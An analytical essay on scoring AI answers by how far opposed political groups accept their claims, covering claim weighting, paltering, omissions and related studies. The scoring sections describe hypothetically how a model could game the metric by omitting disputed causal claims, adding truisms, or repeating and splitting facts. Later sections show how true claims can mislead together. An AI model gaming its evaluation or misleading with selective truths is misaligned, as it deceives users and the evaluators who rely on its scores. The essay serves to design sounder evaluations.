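No published system appears to combine splitting an AI answer into claims, asking opposed groups about each claim, and scoring the answer by the lowest agreement rate among the groups. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related measure that compares AI agents with one another. It splits each agent's text into claims, matches claims with similar content, and checks whether the agents take the same position on them. Its results had a correlation of 0.99 with an agreement score from Polis data, but there were only 16 data points.

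Jiang and colleagues average over all pairs of agents, so a small dissenting group would have limited influence. A claim that one agent makes and another doesn't mention also lowers the score, even though silence is different from disagreement, as with Talk to the City. However, their experiments suggest a risk for the combined design. When agents repeatedly saw a pooled summary of the discussion, they agreed more but discussed a narrower range of information.

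Asking people to judge every claim would take many votes. With 50 people from each side, an answer with 14 claims would need 1,400 votes. Stray and colleagues had about 19 readers per answer.

Small groups also make the lowest rate misleadingly low. Suppose 80% of each side would accept a claim. Chance will usually push one group's result below the other's, and the lower result will average about 77% with 50 raters per side and about 73% with 10. With 10 per side, many claims that have 80% support on both sides would miss a 70% threshold by chance. The organisers could correct for this or show the uncertainty next to each score.

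### A score that rewards content

The next problem is how to combine the claims' scores. Suppose two models answer the question about rent control, and the organisers score each claim by the lower of the two groups' rates. One answer is vague and has three claims, all at 0.9. The other is specific and has eight claims, six at 0.8 and two at 0.3. The six include facts about rents, evictions and the number of flats, while the two at 0.3 say how much of the change rent control caused.

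The average is 0.90 for the vague answer and (6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3) / 8 = 0.675 for the specific one. A developer who used this average to choose between the models would pick the one that told residents less. If the developer used it in training, as others have proposed doing with Community Notes ratings, the model would learn to leave out the two causal claims.

Counting the claims that score above 0.7 reverses the result, because the specific answer has six and the vague one has three. But adding five truisms to the vague answer, such as "Housing is important to families" and "Rents can change over time", can put it ahead again. If each truism has an agreement score of 0.95, the vague answer then has eight claims above 0.7, and its average also rises, to 0.93.

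To stop this, the organisers could give each claim a weight *w* for informativeness, from 0 to 1, and add up the weights of the claims that pass:

score = sum of *w* over all claims with a lowest group rate above 0.7

Suppose a truism gets 0, each claim in the vague answer gets 0.2, and each claim in the specific answer gets 0.6.

| | Vague answer | Vague answer with five truisms | Specific answer | Specific answer without the two causal claims |
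|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.675 | 0.80 |
| Claims above 0.7 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Weighted score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The specific answer gets the higher weighted score, and the truisms no longer add anything. This works only if the score is a weighted sum. In a weighted average, the weights would cancel out because all the claims within each original answer have the same weight, and the vague answer would again score higher, at 0.90 to 0.675.

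With a sum, a model could also cheat by repeating a fact in different words or splitting it into several smaller ones. Removing duplicates, as *CREDENCE* does, would deal with repetition. To deal with splitting, the organisers could require the weights of a fact's parts to add up to no more than the weight of the whole.

The weighted score also gives the specific answer no credit for its two causal claims. It doesn't penalise the model for including them, which is an improvement on the average, but if the claims are true, they may be the most useful part of the answer. A model could score just as well by avoiding every disputed fact. To address this, the organisers could report a second score for well-supported claims that one side rejects.

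Someone also has to set the weights, and the result depends heavily on them. If the vague claims got 0.5 and the specific ones 0.2, the vague answer would win by 1.5 to 1.2. The company that built the model has an interest in weights that suit its own answers. Raters have political interests too. Supporters of rent control, for example, may call the claim about the loss of flats uninformative because it weakens their case. Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that, without better tools for measuring bias, technology executives effectively decide a model's ideological direction. If they chose the weights privately, they would keep some of that power.

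A less subjective method is to agree beforehand on a list of possible histories of the city, and count how many of them each claim rules out. If the histories are equally likely and a claim leaves a share *s* of them possible, its weight could be −log₂(*s*). With eight histories, a truism leaves all eight and gets 0, a claim that leaves four gets 1, and a claim that leaves one gets 3. The organisers would have to divide these numbers by 3 to fit the scale above.

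People still have to write the list of histories. If none of the histories mentions evictions, a claim about evictions rules out none of them and gets no weight. Both groups could propose histories before they see any answers, which would make it harder to choose the list to suit one group.

### True claims that mislead together

A more serious problem, which even good weights would not fix, is that two answers with the same score can give opposite impressions. Suppose one model says that under rent control, rents in controlled flats rose more slowly, tenants moved less often and evictions fell. Another says that the number of flats for rent fell, newcomers searched for longer and fewer people moved to the city. Suppose also that all six claims are true, equally informative and acceptable to more than 80% of each side. The two answers get the same score, but the first makes rent control look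 like a success and the second makes it look like a failure.

Psychologists call it paltering when someone actively uses true statements to create a false impression. Suppose a company's sales have grown for ten years but its manager expects them to be flat next year. If a buyer asks about next year and the manager replies that sales have grown steadily for a decade, the reply is true but misleading. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on this behaviour. It found that paltering was common in negotiations, and that people who paltered tended to get a better deal than people who told the whole truth but were also more likely to end up with no deal. People who paltered focused on the truth of their words, while the people they misled focused on the false impression.

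Scoring each claim separately favors a person who misleads with true statements (paltering). A rater who sees only "The company's sales have grown for ten years" is right to accept it, even if it was used to mislead.

Accurate news stories can have this effect on a large scale. In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) tested how vaccine headlines changed people's intentions to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effects of about 13,000 links popular on Facebook in the US in early 2021, and combined each prediction with the number of times people had seen the link.

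Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation made up 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. A flagged story reduced vaccination intentions more per view, but far more people saw unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that these unflagged stories reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much in total as the flagged ones. One widely read headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating why.

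Claim decomposition would split this headline into claims about a death, its timing and an investigation, and both supporters and opponents of vaccination could accept all three. The headline didn't state that the vaccine had killed the doctor, so there would be no such claim to reject. It also left out how many vaccinated people had not died, and how many people of the same age die in any two weeks. The estimates are limited because the experiments measured intentions instead of actual vaccinations, and the researchers had to predict the effect of most of the links. But the estimates make it hard to treat misleading selections of facts as minor compared with false claims.

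Fact-checking researchers recognise this type of failure. *The Warrant Gap* has a label for evidence that supports a claim on its own but not once a missing condition or contrary fact is known. The paper's system cannot solve the problem, and the paper refers to separate work on half-truths. *NewsBench* judges which way an answer leans partly by what the answer omits and whether the model demands more proof from one side. But it applies these standards to the whole answer, and Forum AI, the organisation behind the benchmark, keeps the full decision procedure private.

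### Rating what is missing

One remedy is to ask raters what the answer left out. After reading the answer that praises rent control, opponents would probably mention the loss of flats. The organisers could turn this into a claim, check it, and ask both groups whether it is true and whether it would change a reader's impression. If most people on each side said yes to both, the answer would lose points for the omission.

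Xu and colleagues have automated a simpler version. Their dataset contains 2,941 debatable questions, each with several partial answers that argue for different views. A small language model scores a model's answer by estimating how easily someone could restate the partial answers from it. The more of their content the answer contains, the better it scores. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.83 with human preferences.

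This measures how many perspectives an answer covers, not whether they deserve to be included. One of the paper's examples asks how crop circles form, and one perspective is that they are signs left by extraterrestrials. A model could improve its score by explaining that view. The dataset's creators checked that each perspective came from a document on a website they considered trustworthy, but a document can describe a belief without showing that it is true. For a factual question, the organisers would need to give credit for adding missing evidence instead of missing opinions.

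Adding every omitted point would also make answers too long to read. Stray and colleagues note that including one group's view can reduce another group's approval. A sensible rule might be to add an omitted point only if it could reverse the impression an answer gives.

### Rating the links and the conclusion

The organisers could also ask raters to vote on the connections between claims. If an answer says that landlords sold their properties "because of" rent control, the causal link should be a separate claim. If it says "therefore the city should end rent control", raters should judge whether the conclusion follows, as well as whether the facts are true.

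Rating each claim separately would miss a conclusion that the answer implies but doesn't state, as the headline about the doctor did. The organisers could ask a few readers from each side to write down what they think the answer suggests, then have all the raters judge those conclusions. They could also ask readers a factual question after they read the answer, such as what share of vaccinated people they think died from the vaccine, and compare the replies with the evidence. An answer that makes readers' estimates less accurate is misleading, even if every sentence in it is true.

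Ratings of the whole answer would be useful too. If opponents of rent control accept every sentence in an answer but strongly disapprove of the answer as a whole, it may have left out something important. They may also dislike the conclusion it seems to support, so the organisers would have to ask them why they disapprove. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push a model designed to win approval from both sides towards accuracy. They have not yet tested this on factual disputes.

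Finally, an answer can include the conclusion that follows from each set of values. An answer about rent control might read: "These results favour keeping the policy if protecting sitting tenants matters most to you, and ending it if making room for newcomers matters most." People on both sides could accept this sentence while disagreeing about what the council should do. Unlike "The effects were mixed", it shows each reader how the facts bear on the decision.

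*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in a similar way. It extracts an argument's claims and premises and first checks whether the premises support the claim. A language model then interprets the argument from up to three of six worldviews, including libertarian, religious-conservative and communist, and explains where those worldviews disagree. In one example, the claim that a universal basic income would reduce poverty fits a social democrat's belief in collective welfare but conflicts with a libertarian's view of property rights.

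In one study, 52 participants rated their understanding of these explanations at 4.07 out of 5. But all described themselves as politically centrist, so the study cannot show whether libertarians or communists would accept the system's account of their views. Three philosophy students also rated how important various factors were to each worldview, and their ratings correlated with the system's settings at only 0.33. The researchers did not test whether the reasoning was correct.

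TruthSplit also keeps the premises fixed while it changes the values. If the premises are a biased selection, the reasoning for every worldview will start from the same incomplete facts. *Polistemics* (2026) compared how well models represented different political parties in Germany and the Netherlands, and it suggests that the quality of the information matters a great deal. With good information, the German parties' scores were all between 94% and 99%. Gaps between the parties grew when the information was imperfect, and they came mostly from unfaithful summaries and poor handling of uncertainty, and only slightly from partiality. An answer about rent control that lists the right values but leaves out the loss of flats could mislead people on both sides.
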